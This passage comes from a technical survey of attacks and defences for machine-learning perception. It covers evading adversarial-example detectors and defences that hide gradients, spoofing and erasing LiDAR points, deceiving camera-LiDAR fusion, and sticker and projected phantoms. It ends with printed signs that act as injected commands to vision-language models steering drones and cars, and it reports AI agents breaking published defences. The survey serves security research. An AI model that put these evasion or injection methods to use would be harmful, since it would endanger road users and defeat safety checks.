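Without the penalty, the attack makes the smallest change that reaches the classifier's boundary. This changes both numbers equally, and the detector rejects the result. A penalty weight of 1 moves b part of the way back. A weight of 2 returns b to the edge of the accepted range, and a changes more to compensate, which makes the perturbation 12% longer than it was without the penalty. At exactly 2 the input only just reaches the boundary, so a real attacker would add a small margin.

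The same detector works well against random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each number would make the system misread this stop sign as a speed limit sign about 8% of the time, and the detector would reject about seven in eight of those errors.

The two goals can conflict, because a step that helps against the classifier may undo progress against the detector. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) avoids this by making each step towards one goal at right angles to the direction that affects the other. In the example, the best direction against the classifier is (1, 1), and the detector responds only to changes along (0, 1). Removing that part leaves (1, 0), which moves the input towards "speed limit" without affecting the detector.

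A real picture has far more than two numbers for an attacker to change. Take a linear classifier that gives n numbers equal weight, and a detector that forbids any change to k of them. The detector lengthens the shortest successful perturbation by a factor of √(n/(n − k)). For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 numbers, forbidding changes to 100 of them lengthens it by less than 2%, and forbidding changes to half of them lengthens it by 41%. Real classifiers and detectors are not this simple, but the calculation suggests why testing a few properties hinders the attacker so little.

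### Ten detectors under attack

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The weakest attacker does not know that a detector exists. The second knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters. The strongest has full white-box knowledge.

The table shows results for six of the detectors. The third column covers an attacker unaware of the detector. The last column gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbation a white-box attacker needed, first without the detector and then with it.

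| Detector | Pictures | Caught when the attacker is unaware | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| extra class for adversarial pictures | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| separate second classifier | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| second classifier on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| density in feature space | MNIST | effective, no rate given | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| disagreement under dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |
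| blurring before classification | MNIST | 80% no longer misclassified | no increase |

The white-box attack evaded all ten detectors. The density and dropout detectors forced it to use perturbations large enough for people to begin to notice on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, every attack still produced images that looked the same as the originals.

Part of the problem was that the designers had tested their detectors on weak attacks. The detector that used the network's inner layers caught 99% of the examples from simple methods such as the fast gradient sign method. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, it caught only 81% and rejected 28% of genuine pictures, even though the attacker was not trying to evade it.

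Other detectors relied on a peculiarity of the data. Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis, which rewrites each picture as a sum of standard patterns. Adversarial digits contained unusually large amounts of the patterns that vary least across the training set. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the MNIST pictures, where genuine pixels are almost always exactly zero and ordinary attacks leave small positive values. An attacker can evade this detector by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between adversarial and genuine pictures disappeared.

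The density detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs, failed on CIFAR-10 for a more basic reason. In 80% of cases the adversarial picture had a higher density than the original, so by this measure it looked more typical of its false class than the original did of its true class.

Restricting what the classifier receives did not help much either. One defence kept only the first 25 of each digit image's 784 principal components, and the attacker then needed a perturbation nearly three times as large. But the defence required a simpler type of network, which was still easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network (the usual type for images).

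Dropout was the most effective of the ten, and it shows how easily a researcher can mistake a poor attack for a good defence. Carlini and Wagner first attacked a single function that combined the classifier's scores with the detector's measure of disagreement, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting inputs. The disagreement measure depended on probabilities that vary over several orders of magnitude, so no choice of weight worked for gradient descent. They then dropped that measure from the function and attacked several fixed copies of the network at once, each with different parts switched off. If all the copies give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to detect. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed perturbations about five times as large as without the defence, but people still could not see them.

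Keeping the detector's parameters secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained a defended network, with an extra class for adversarial images, on each half. They created adversarial images using one network and tested them on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

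### Defences that hide the gradient

The first attack on dropout failed because the gradient was of little use, which is much the same reason PGD failed against several defences that clean the picture. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But a larger change can alter the rounded value while staying within the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.031). For example, raising a pixel from 0.24 to 0.27 raises its rounded value from 0.2 to 0.3.

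Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and circumvented seven of nine. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the three ways such defences obscure the gradient. Some include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful derivative. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes from run to run. Still others feed the output of one network evaluation into the next many times, which makes the gradient shrink towards zero or grow without limit.

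Athalye and colleagues developed separate attacks on defences that rely on rounding, randomness or long chains of computation. Against rounding, the attacker runs the real defence to get the answer but computes the gradient as if rounding left the number unchanged. Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Against long chains, the attacker can often rewrite the problem in other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain.

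Detectors can hide gradients in the same way. If a detector outputs only "accept" or "reject", a small change to the picture usually doesn't change the output, so the attacker has to find a smooth quantity underlying the decision, such as the density, to use as the penalty.

### Why a reject option adds little

The failures of individual detectors leave open whether a better one could succeed. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) addresses this by proving a link between the two tasks. In the paper, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust up to distance ε on a clean picture x with true class y if it classifies x as y and, for every input within ε of x, either answers y or rejects the input.

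From any such detector one can construct a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. Given a possibly altered picture x̂, the classifier works in two steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts, output its class.
2. If the detector rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the class of that input.

Suppose the attacker has moved the clean picture x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search must then succeed, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input x', but x' is at most ε/2 from x̂ and therefore at most ε from x. The detector can only have assigned such an input to y, so the answer is correct whichever input the search finds.

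The same argument explains why error-correcting codes can detect more errors than they can correct. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors, since only three errors turn 000 into 111. But the receiver can correct only one error, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to what it received.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects an input if the original classifier assigns a different class to any point within ε/2 of it. However, it also rejects clean pictures on which the original classifier was not robust.

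The constructed classifier is impractical because step 2 searches all the inputs within a given distance, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for a neural network. The theorem shows that a very good detector would imply a very robust but very slow classifier. This doesn't rule out good detectors, and the strength of the argument against them depends on how surprising such a classifier would be. Tramèr argues that it would be very surprising, because classifiers seem to lack training data, not computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training pictures and falls short only on new ones, and the construction uses no extra data. He acknowledges that the question is unsettled.

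Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy for perturbations up to a Euclidean length of 2.9, which implies 75% for a classifier at 1.45, where the best actual classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector. Better classifiers have appeared since, but some of the claims still look implausible. A detector from 2018 was reported to have at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 20/255 per pixel value, which implies 81% for a classifier at 10/255. The best model in RobustBench's 2026 comparison reached 75.28% at the easier limit of 8/255.

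Certified results closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had 39% accuracy with changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% with changes of up to 8/255. Rejecting inputs seems to let a defender handle perturbations about twice as large, which is useful but does not solve the problem. The proof requires a proper measure of distance, so it does not apply to stickers or patches, whose size researchers usually give as the number of adjacent pixels covered.

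### Checks along an audio pipeline

A detector can examine earlier stages of processing as well as the model's final input. In a speech system, a microphone records the sound wave, a converter samples it, and software often turns the samples into a spectrogram, which shows how much of each frequency is present at each moment. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, looked for signs of tampering at each stage in systems that identify speakers by voice, which some banks use.

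One sign of an adversarial input is a broken symmetry in its spectrogram. The spectrogram of any real sound contains each value twice, in mirror image, and some systems keep both halves. Attacks that alter the spectrogram directly, including the fast gradient sign method and PGD, change the halves independently, which a single line of code can detect. An attacker who knows about the check can preserve the symmetry, but this requires a larger perturbation and more computation. An attack on the sound samples preserves the symmetry automatically.

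Another sign is sound at frequencies that a real recording would lack. A recording with 16,000 samples per second can represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, but the filter in a real analog-to-digital converter cuts off somewhat lower. Some attacks put their perturbation between these two limits because people hardly hear it there, but this placement makes it easy for software to detect.

Travers and colleagues argue that attackers should aim for plausible audio rather than imperceptible changes. Changes that a listener cannot hear are very hard to achieve, and they are unnecessary because a listener at a bank has no clean original for comparison. The sample only has to sound as if it could have come from an ordinary source, such as a noisy telephone line. An earlier attack that hid commands in songs fails this test. Listeners with minimal training marked its samples as abnormal in 93.7%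 of cases, and a bank investigating a suspicious login would not expect to hear music.

Their own white-box attack combines the loss for the wanted speaker with penalties computed at the intermediate stages of the pipeline, much as Carlini and Wagner add a penalty for the detector. It changes the digital audio more than earlier attacks did, but listeners in an online study found the results at least as plausible. The black-box version was less successful. The attacker has to imitate the pipeline's intermediate values as well as its final outputs to pass the internal checks, and errors in that imitation make the sample easier to detect. Several simple checks at different stages may therefore hinder an attacker without access to the system more than one elaborate detector at the end.

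### Raising the cost of an attack

Defenders can reply that few real attackers have white-box knowledge. Many use crude methods, like the people who held up masks and pictures of others to a face verification service, and a detector may stop them. Even a detector that fails in the worst case may be worth installing if it makes attacks slower, more expensive or less reliable.

Detectors also hinder an attacker who can make only a few queries. Black-box attacks often need hundreds of attempts, and the attacker learns less from a rejection than from a class and a score. An operator can also count the rejections and block whoever causes them. This works for an online service, but not for a car whose camera model the attacker can buy and test at home.

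Carlini and Wagner's results only partly support this reply. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had reported, even when the attacker did not know about them, and an attacker who knew only the type of detector could often defeat it. Rejecting inputs also has a drawback, since an attacker who cannot produce a false answer may still be able to cause rejections, as with randomised smoothing.

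The cost argument also depends on how much skilled work an adaptive attack takes. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code by themselves, could do this work. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences of image classifiers against adversarial examples and got 51 implementations from 46 papers running. They added 24 simplified defences from a training course. For each defence, an agent received the code and 1,000 pictures, which it had to alter within a fixed limit. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures was less than half its accuracy on the originals.

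The latest results come from the conference version of July 2025, in which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested newer models:

| Attacker | Published defences broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences in the earlier tests, so the researchers built an agent that works through four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable, try the one-step attack, then extend it to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on published defences in the first version, completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Many failures had little to do with security. For example, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, because the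 agents kept calling functions that version lacks. When the agent obtained a gradient, the gradient sometimes pointed in a useless direction, and the agent never found the fix that a human expert would look for.

A defence that survived these agents may therefore still be weak. The researchers also caution that a successful attack does not prove a defence is weak, since they may have run some defences with poor settings, and other researchers had already published attacks on several. The cost was low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence depending on the model. The figures are more than a year old, and current agents would probably break more of the defences.

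Work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invent new attack algorithms instead of applying known ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that most language model defences are no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks.

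## Fake and erased objects in LiDAR and fused sensors

LiDAR data are easier to check for tampering than photographs, because each genuine point comes from a pulse of light that left the sensor at a known time, travelled in a straight line and hit something solid. A false point may therefore contradict the points around it. Photographs have few such physical constraints, since almost any array of pixel values could be a picture of something. Manufacturers have also built in protection against pulses from other LiDARs nearby, and researchers have since tested it against deliberate attacks.

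### How a false return creates or hides a point

A LiDAR fires a short laser pulse, waits for the echo and calculates the distance to the reflecting surface as

d = c(t_echo − t_fire) / 2,

where c is the speed of light and the division by two allows for the return trip. The echo from a pedestrian 20 metres away arrives after about 133 nanoseconds, and an error of one nanosecond shifts the point by 15 centimetres. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions, usually about ten times a second for the whole scene. The results form a point cloud, in which a trained detector looks for cars, pedestrians and other objects.

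A LiDAR receiver cannot determine where a pulse of light came from using the light alone. If an attacker's pulse arrives while the receiver is detecting light and is stronger than the true echo, the sensor uses the attacker's pulse to calculate distance. One false pulse can therefore remove the real point and create a false one elsewhere.

In the simplest attack, called a relay attack, a spoofing device receives each LiDAR pulse and sends one back. Like a radar repeater, the device can create false points only in its own direction and at its own distance or beyond. To make a false obstacle appear between itself and the car, it has to fire before the LiDAR's pulse reaches it. This requires predicting the LiDAR's next pulses, which is possible with older models because they fire in a fixed rhythm.

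*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reviews several ways to hide a real object. One moves the object's points to within about a metre of the sensor, where most LiDARs discard readings as unreliable. An earlier group removed about 4,000 points this way, enough to hide a pedestrian. Another adds points inside the object's outline. Real objects return points mostly from their surface, so a detector may not recognise an object that seems full of points.

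### Injected obstacles and checks on occlusion

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, attacked Velodyne's VLP-16, a rotating 16-beam LiDAR. They could place false points at all 16 vertical angles and across 8 degrees horizontally, from more than ten metres away, by timing laser pulses to the sensor's firing sequence. They could reliably place about 60 points per scan, whereas a real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points across 15 degrees. They therefore used white-box knowledge of the detector to find an adversarial example, an arrangement of a few points that it would classify as an obstacle.

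In 2020 Sun and colleagues showed that an attacker can fool a detector without knowing how it works. Detectors learn to recognise cars that return few points because they are far away or mostly hidden. The number of points falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a car that returns 2,000 points at 6 metres returns about 200 at 19 metres. An attacker can record such a sparse pattern and replay it a few metres in front of the victim. The detector accepts the pattern as a car because it does not check whether an unobstructed car that close would return more points.

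Sun and colleagues also proposed two defences, CARLO and SVF. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe and rebuild both in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. CARLO uses the fact that light does not pass through a car. Suppose 2,000 beams cross the space where the detector reports a car, and the attacker controls 200 of them. The other 1,800 continue to the road or buildings behind and return points from there. If too many beams seem to have passed through the object, CARLO rejects it. SVF changes the detector itself, giving each point a confidence score based on how the scene looks from the sensor's position. ShadowCatcher, a third defence from other researchers, examines the region behind an object, where a solid body should leave a shadow without points.

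In tests by Hallyburton and colleagues, CARLO and SVF greatly reduced the success rate of attacks that inject fake obstacles just ahead of the car, as Sun and colleagues had reported. ShadowCatcher did worse under more realistic assumptions than its designers had claimed.

CARLO works best when the attacker can inject only a small number of points. Attackers could inject about 10 points in 2017 and 200 in 2020. With better optics and electronics, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues injected more than 6,000 into the VLP-16, across more than 80 degrees, which is enough to cover the whole visible surface of a nearby car. Almost no beams pass through this false car, and it has a shadow like a real one, because the beams that would have reached the ground behind it now end at false points. The attacker also no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detector, because the point cloud contains the shape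 of a car.

Individual points on the false car were still off by about 10 centimetres within a scan, and the car's position varied by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next.

### Consistency over time

Temporal detectors such as ADoPT and PhyScout are designed to detect those jumps. They compare successive scans to check whether an object persists and moves as a real one would. At ten scans per second, a jump of 35 centimetres between scans corresponds to a speed of 3.5 metres per second, and a parked car could not produce such jumps back and forth.

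A temporal check also has to allow for ordinary errors, because the outlines that a detector draws around real cars shift between scans too, particularly when the cars are distant or partly hidden. As with satellite positions, an attacker can avoid the alarm by keeping each change within the normal range of error. The 35-centimetre jumps came from imprecise triggering in the spoofing equipment, so better equipment might reduce them.

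In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of attacks and defences, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain that temporal checks can still be useful because many attacks succeed in some scans and fail in others, or put the false object in slightly the wrong place. The checks work best outdoors, where there are many fixed features for comparison. They are least useful against an attacker who can keep the false object steady for several seconds. Hallyburton and colleagues showed in simulation that a sequence of false points can also deceive the tracking software.

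### Randomised timing and pulse fingerprints

When two cars with LiDARs approach each other, one sensor may receive the other's pulses and report objects that do not exist. Newer LiDARs have two features to prevent this. Timing randomisation varies the interval between shots, so another sensor's pulses appear at a different distance each time and produce scattered points instead of a solid object. Pulse fingerprinting marks the LiDAR's own pulses. Manufacturers don't publish the details, but researchers believe the sensor sends pulses in pairs, changes the interval within each pair at random, and accepts only echoes with the matching interval.

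The effect of timing randomisation on a chosen false object follows from the distance formula. Suppose the attacker expects a shot at a certain moment and times a pulse to create a point at distance d. If the LiDAR fires later than expected by a random time r, the point appears at

d' = d − cr/2.

An attacker would have to predict the timing of each laser pulse to within about 0.7 nanoseconds to keep the points of a false car within 10 centimetres of their intended positions. Random shifts in pulse timing spread over 100 nanoseconds would scatter the points over 15 metres.

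Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested this on seven LiDARs. They used synchronised pulses on the two older models. Synchronisation was impossible on the newer ones, so they fired rapid pulses without timing them and counted how many false points appeared anywhere.

| LiDAR | Feature against interference | False points | Chosen shape possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | yes |
| VLP-32c | none | 9,711 | no |
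| Horizon | timing randomisation | 19,182 | no |
| Helios | timing randomisation | 3,203 | no |
| L515 | timing randomisation | 321 | no |
| OS1-32 | timing randomisation | 28 | no |
| XT32 | fingerprinting | 113 | no |

Only the VLP-16, the sole model used in most earlier attacks, allowed the attacker to inject an object of a chosen shape. The VLP-32c's protection was accidental. It fires two lasers at once, so the attacker's wide beam affects both measurements and false points appear in pairs at the same distance. On the other five sensors, features designed to prevent interference also blocked the injection of a chosen object.

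Even among LiDARs with timing randomisation, the number of scattered points ranged from 28 to more than 19,000, partly because some randomise more strongly than others. Data sheets do not state how strongly a LiDAR randomises, so Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues had to measure it. They warn that weak randomisation may leave an attacker some control over the points. A buyer therefore learns little from knowing only that a LiDAR has the feature.

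More recent work still treats the feature as a strong defence. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack on vehicles that use LiDAR to work out their own position. The attack requires a known scan pattern, and the paper recommends LiDARs with randomised pulses as a countermeasure. It also suggests that future attackers could return to the relay method. Randomised timing does not hinder a relay, because a relay responds to each pulse when it arrives. A relay that copied both pulses of a pair would presumably reproduce the fingerprint too, but it still could not make an object appear closer to the LiDAR than the relay itself.

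### Erasing objects without knowing the timing

An attacker can hide a car without controlling where the false points appear. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues developed a high-frequency removal attack, which sends pulses so rapidly that at least one is likely to arrive while the LiDAR waits for each echo. A LiDAR with a range of 150 metres waits for one microsecond. The false pulses arrive at random moments within that time, so the real points jump to random distances or disappear, and the shape of the car is lost. The attack could remove more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars.

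Timing randomisation does nothing against this attack, because adding a random shift to a random arrival time leaves it random. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* reports that the researchers still recommended both features for all future self-driving vehicles as cheap protection against injected objects, but knew of no effective defence against the removal of real objects.

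High-frequency removal is close to jamming, and *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) classifies it as jamming. The paper describes the resulting point cloud as nearly random noise. The false points are statistically similar to real returns, so software cannot recover the scene simply by deleting them. The paper instead tries to reconstruct the scene from the full waveform, which is the light intensity the receiver records over time, before the sensor reduces it to points.

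Detecting the attack should be easier than repairing the damage. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), jamming a LiDAR usually causes abrupt changes in point density, which a monitor could detect. But an ordinary object detector only looks for shapes it was trained to recognise. If it finds none in the scattered points, it reports no object, and the car may treat the road as clear, as happened with the jammed parking sensors.

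Fingerprinting at first seemed to be the answer to removal as well, since few random pulses have the right interval. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, found a way around it. The sensor must accept small timing errors, so let T_α be the error it tolerates and T_A the interval between attack pulses. Their estimate of the chance that a false pair passes is

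min(1, T_α / T_A).

One measurement in ten is vulnerable if the attack pulses are ten times as far apart as the tolerance, and every measurement is vulnerable if they are closer together than the tolerance, whatever interval the LiDAR uses. But a laser that fires this fast heats up and loses the power it needs to outshine the true echo. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues solved this by firing only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. The attacker needs to know the LiDAR's rotation roughly, but doesn't have to predict individual shots. On three commercial LiDARs with fingerprinting, this adaptive attack removed more than 96% of the points within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

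A two-pulse fingerprint is enough to reject signals from another LiDAR, which fires at an ordinary rate and matches the interval only by chance. It is weak against an attacker who can try all the intervals at once. A GPS receiver, by comparison, recognises each bit by a code of 20,460 chips. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues doubt that LiDAR makers can simply add more pulses, because the extra light could harm eyes, and spreading the same energy over more pulses would shorten the sensor's range.

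Designers are now looking for stronger fingerprints. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a chip meant to use only echoes of its own laser, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. It assumes the attacker cannot predict each shot's random parameters. This is the right kind of attacker to design against, though the adaptive attack on timing fingerprints did not need to predict anything. Fingerprints also protect only the light on its way to the sensor. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* considers malicious software inside the LiDAR, which could alter the points after the receiver has accepted a genuine echo.

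### False points on the camera's line of sight

Adding a camera should expose most false LiDAR objects, because the attacker's laser does not make a matching object appear in the camera image. Hallyburton and colleagues confirmed this for "naive" attacks, which place false points without regard to the camera's view. Against some systems that combined the two sensors, fewer than 1% of these attacks succeeded.

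They then designed an attack around something a single camera cannot measure. A camera projects a point X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres ahead onto the image position

(u, v) = (fX/Z, fY/Z),

where f depends on the lens. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same number leaves u and v unchanged. A point 2 metres to the left and 40 metres ahead therefore falls on the same pixel as one 1 metre to the left and 20 metres ahead. In the language of the residual test, distance along the line of sight is the camera's blind direction.

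The frustum attack exploits this. The attacker picks a real car and places false LiDAR points in the frustum, the widening region of space that projects into the car's outline in the image. The camera detects a car in that direction, and the LiDAR detects an object in the same direction at the wrong distance. The two detections seem consistent, so the fused result may be a car at 20 metres when the real one is at 40. The victim's vehicle might then brake hard. If the false points are further away than the real car, the vehicle might fail to brake in time. Some systems match each object in the image to only one object in the point cloud, so accepting the false position also removes the real car from the output.

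The attacker needs to know only roughly where the real car is. Earlier attacks had imitated the outline of a vehicle, but Hallyburton and colleagues found that a random cluster of points worked about as well. They ran more than 75 million simulated attacks on three systems that used LiDAR alone and five that also used a camera. All eight were significantly vulnerable, and existing defences against LiDAR spoofing did not reliably detect the attack. The researchers also used real spoofing hardware to confirm that an attacker could place points in the required way.

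Their attacker could inject up to 200 points at chosen positions, an assumption taken from work on older LiDARs. The simulated clusters varied by only about 10 centimetres along the line of sight, so strong timing randomisation would scatter them too. In this case the defence against interference protects the fused system better than the second sensor does. A second camera, mounted some distance from the first, would also help in principle. Near objects shift more between the two pictures than distant ones, so the system could measure distance in a way that the attacker's laser does not alter. This would help only if the software compares that measurement with the LiDAR's.

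### A phantom in both sensors

An attacker who can also deceive the camera does not need a real car to disguise the false LiDAR points. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) propose projecting an infrared pattern that makes the camera see an object while a second device injects matching points into the LiDAR data. The attacker must know the sensors' relative positions to line up the false points with the false image.

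They tested the idea on 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of camera and LiDAR recordings from real roads. They added a false vehicle to 200 scenes and a false pedestrian to the other 200, each between 20 and 40 metres ahead. A detection counted if it had the right class, roughly the right position and a confidence above 0.5. The system detected 176 of the false vehicles (88%) and 166 of the false pedestrians (83%), or 342 false objects in all (85.5%).

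These figures are weak evidence of how well a physical attack would work, because Khan and Hasan edited the sensor data in software and used no laser or projector. They acknowledge that sunlight, reflections, sensor noise and the movement of the car could disrupt a real attack. An attacker would have to update both signals continuously and keep them within the same fusion cycle, typically tens of milliseconds. The false points would also have to form a chosen shape, and Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues could achieve this on only one of the seven LiDARs they tested, the VLP-16.

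The phantoms were copies of real cars and pedestrians from other KITTI scenes. A working detector should recognise them, since both the image and the LiDAR points come from real objects. The 85.5% may therefore mostly reflect how often this detector finds real objects at those distances. Its detection rate for unaltered objects would show whether this is so, but Khan and Hasan do not report it.

Khan and Hasan also give no baseline with only one sensor deceived, so it is impossible to say how much the agreement between the sensors contributed. The detector, PointPillars, was originally designed for LiDAR data. In this system each point also carries camera information, but PointPillars might have detected many of the phantoms from the points alone. In one illustrated scene, they attribute a phantom pedestrian to the injected point cloud without mentioning the image.

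The pedestrian result also depends on the confidence threshold. The detected fake pedestrians had a median confidence of 0.56, so a threshold of 0.6 would have rejected more than half of them, but also some real people.

The attack still works in principle, because no comparison between the two sensors can detect a fake object that matches perfectly in both. The experiment does not establish how close to a perfect match a roadside attacker could get.

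### From a false object to a wrong manoeuvre

A false detection does harm only if it gets through the rest of the driving software. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers with this in mind and found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against sensor fusion. They didn't count how many attacks changed the behaviour of a complete vehicle. An older survey, *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2023), found 103 possible ways for spoofed sensor data to make a car, drone or robot act harmfully, of which earlier work had demonstrated 26.

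Until recently, there was little evidence on physical attacks on LiDAR. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues list eight earlier papers. Three involved a moving target, at no more than 5 kilometres per hour, and none attacked a vehicle controlled by driving software.

In their own experiments, roadside equipment found and followed the LiDAR on an approaching car from 110 metres away, at speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour. At 60 kilometres per hour, the original removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was within its braking distance of 20 metres. The adaptive attack on fingerprinting succeeded every time, but only until the car was 40 metres away, so the car would still have room to stop if the hidden object reappeared then.

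They also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, and both injected and erased objects had serious effects. In the removal test, the vehicle failed to detect an SUV-sized obstacle and drove into a mock parked car. This is strong evidence that LiDAR attacks can cause a crash, but it comes from one driving system on a prepared site. The road was straight and flat, and the attackers knew the height of the LiDAR, so they only had to aim from side to side. At 100 metres, aiming one degree off misses the target by 1.7 metres.

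Zhang, Luo and colleagues give several reasons why fooling a detector may not change how the vehicle drives. Tracking software ignores an object that appears for a single scan and keeps tracking one that briefly disappears, so the attacker has to keep up the deception. A false obstacle usually causes hard braking only if it is close, and close objects need the most points. Complete driving systems also contain rules that laboratory set-ups lack. Baidu's Apollo, another open-source system, smooths the paths of detected objects and may not predict the movement of a nearly stationary one. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out might therefore work on a prediction model tested alone but fail on Apollo.

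The later stages can also make a small error worse. A false car at medium distance may not cause braking by itself, but if it seems to be moving into the victim's path, the prediction software can forecast an imminent collision. The attacker then doesn't have to create an object at close range, which is difficult, but must keep the false car's movement believable over many scans.

Fusion can fail if one sensor's data arrive late. In a test on recorded drives, Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second before a widely used fusion model combined them with the camera images. The model put some objects in the wrong place and missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead, although every LiDAR point was genuine.

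## Signs, projections and patterns placed in a camera's view

An attacker needs lasers and fast electronics to forge LiDAR points, but a sheet of printed paper can be enough to mislead a camera system. The attacker changes the scene, the camera records it accurately, and the trained model misinterprets the image. Checks for tampering with the sensor or its data don't help, because the attacker hasn't tampered with either.

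### Stickers and phantoms

The best-known example is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers that look like ordinary vandalism to a driver. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed the stickers to make a classifier mistake the sign for a speed limit sign. The intended reading was 45 miles per hour, according to Fleet Management Weekly's *Researchers Hack a Self-Driving Car by Putting Stickers on Street Signs*.

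Running PGD on a single stored picture would not produce stickers that work on a road. It computes a perturbation for one exact picture, whereas a sign grows, tilts and changes brightness as the car approaches, and the printer and the lens alter its colours and edges. The attacker therefore looks for one pattern that works on average over many views:

min over δ of E[ L(θ, t(x + δ), y') ].

Here x is the sign, δ the pattern, y' the class the attacker wants, and t a random view with its own distance, angle, lighting and blur. At each step the attacker draws a batch of views, averages their gradients and adjusts the pattern, keeping it within the area of the stickers and limiting it to printable colours. Changes that help in some views and hurt in others cancel out in the average. The resulting pattern tends to consist of large, high-contrast shapes, which survive blur and distance. Resizing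 or shifting each picture at random before classification would therefore give little protection, as with the randomised defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated.

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) used images that needed no optimisation. They projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a road, and inserted a road sign into a digital billboard advertisement for a fraction of a second. Two commercial driver-assistance systems reacted to these phantoms as if they were real. The researchers also built a countermeasure that judges an object by its light, context, surface and depth, in effect checking whether cues within one camera's picture agree. It caught 99.4% of phantoms without a false alarm, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020). It would probably work less well against a printed sign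 on a post, which has the light, surface and depth of a real sign.

### Printed text taken as a command

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Researchers have begun to use them to choose actions for drones and cars in situations that engineers did not plan for. A model that can follow a road worker's handwritten sign can also follow a sign written by an attacker.

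In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B. In the first of three tasks, a drone in an emergency has to choose the safer of two roofs, and the attacker puts a sign on the dangerous one. The second uses DriveLM, a driving system in which the model answers a series of questions about pictures from six cameras and then chooses an action. In a typical scene, a car waits while pedestrians cross, and the attacker's sign tells it to move. The third uses CloudTrack, drone software that finds and follows objects. The drone is looking for a particular police car, and the attacker puts text on a different car.

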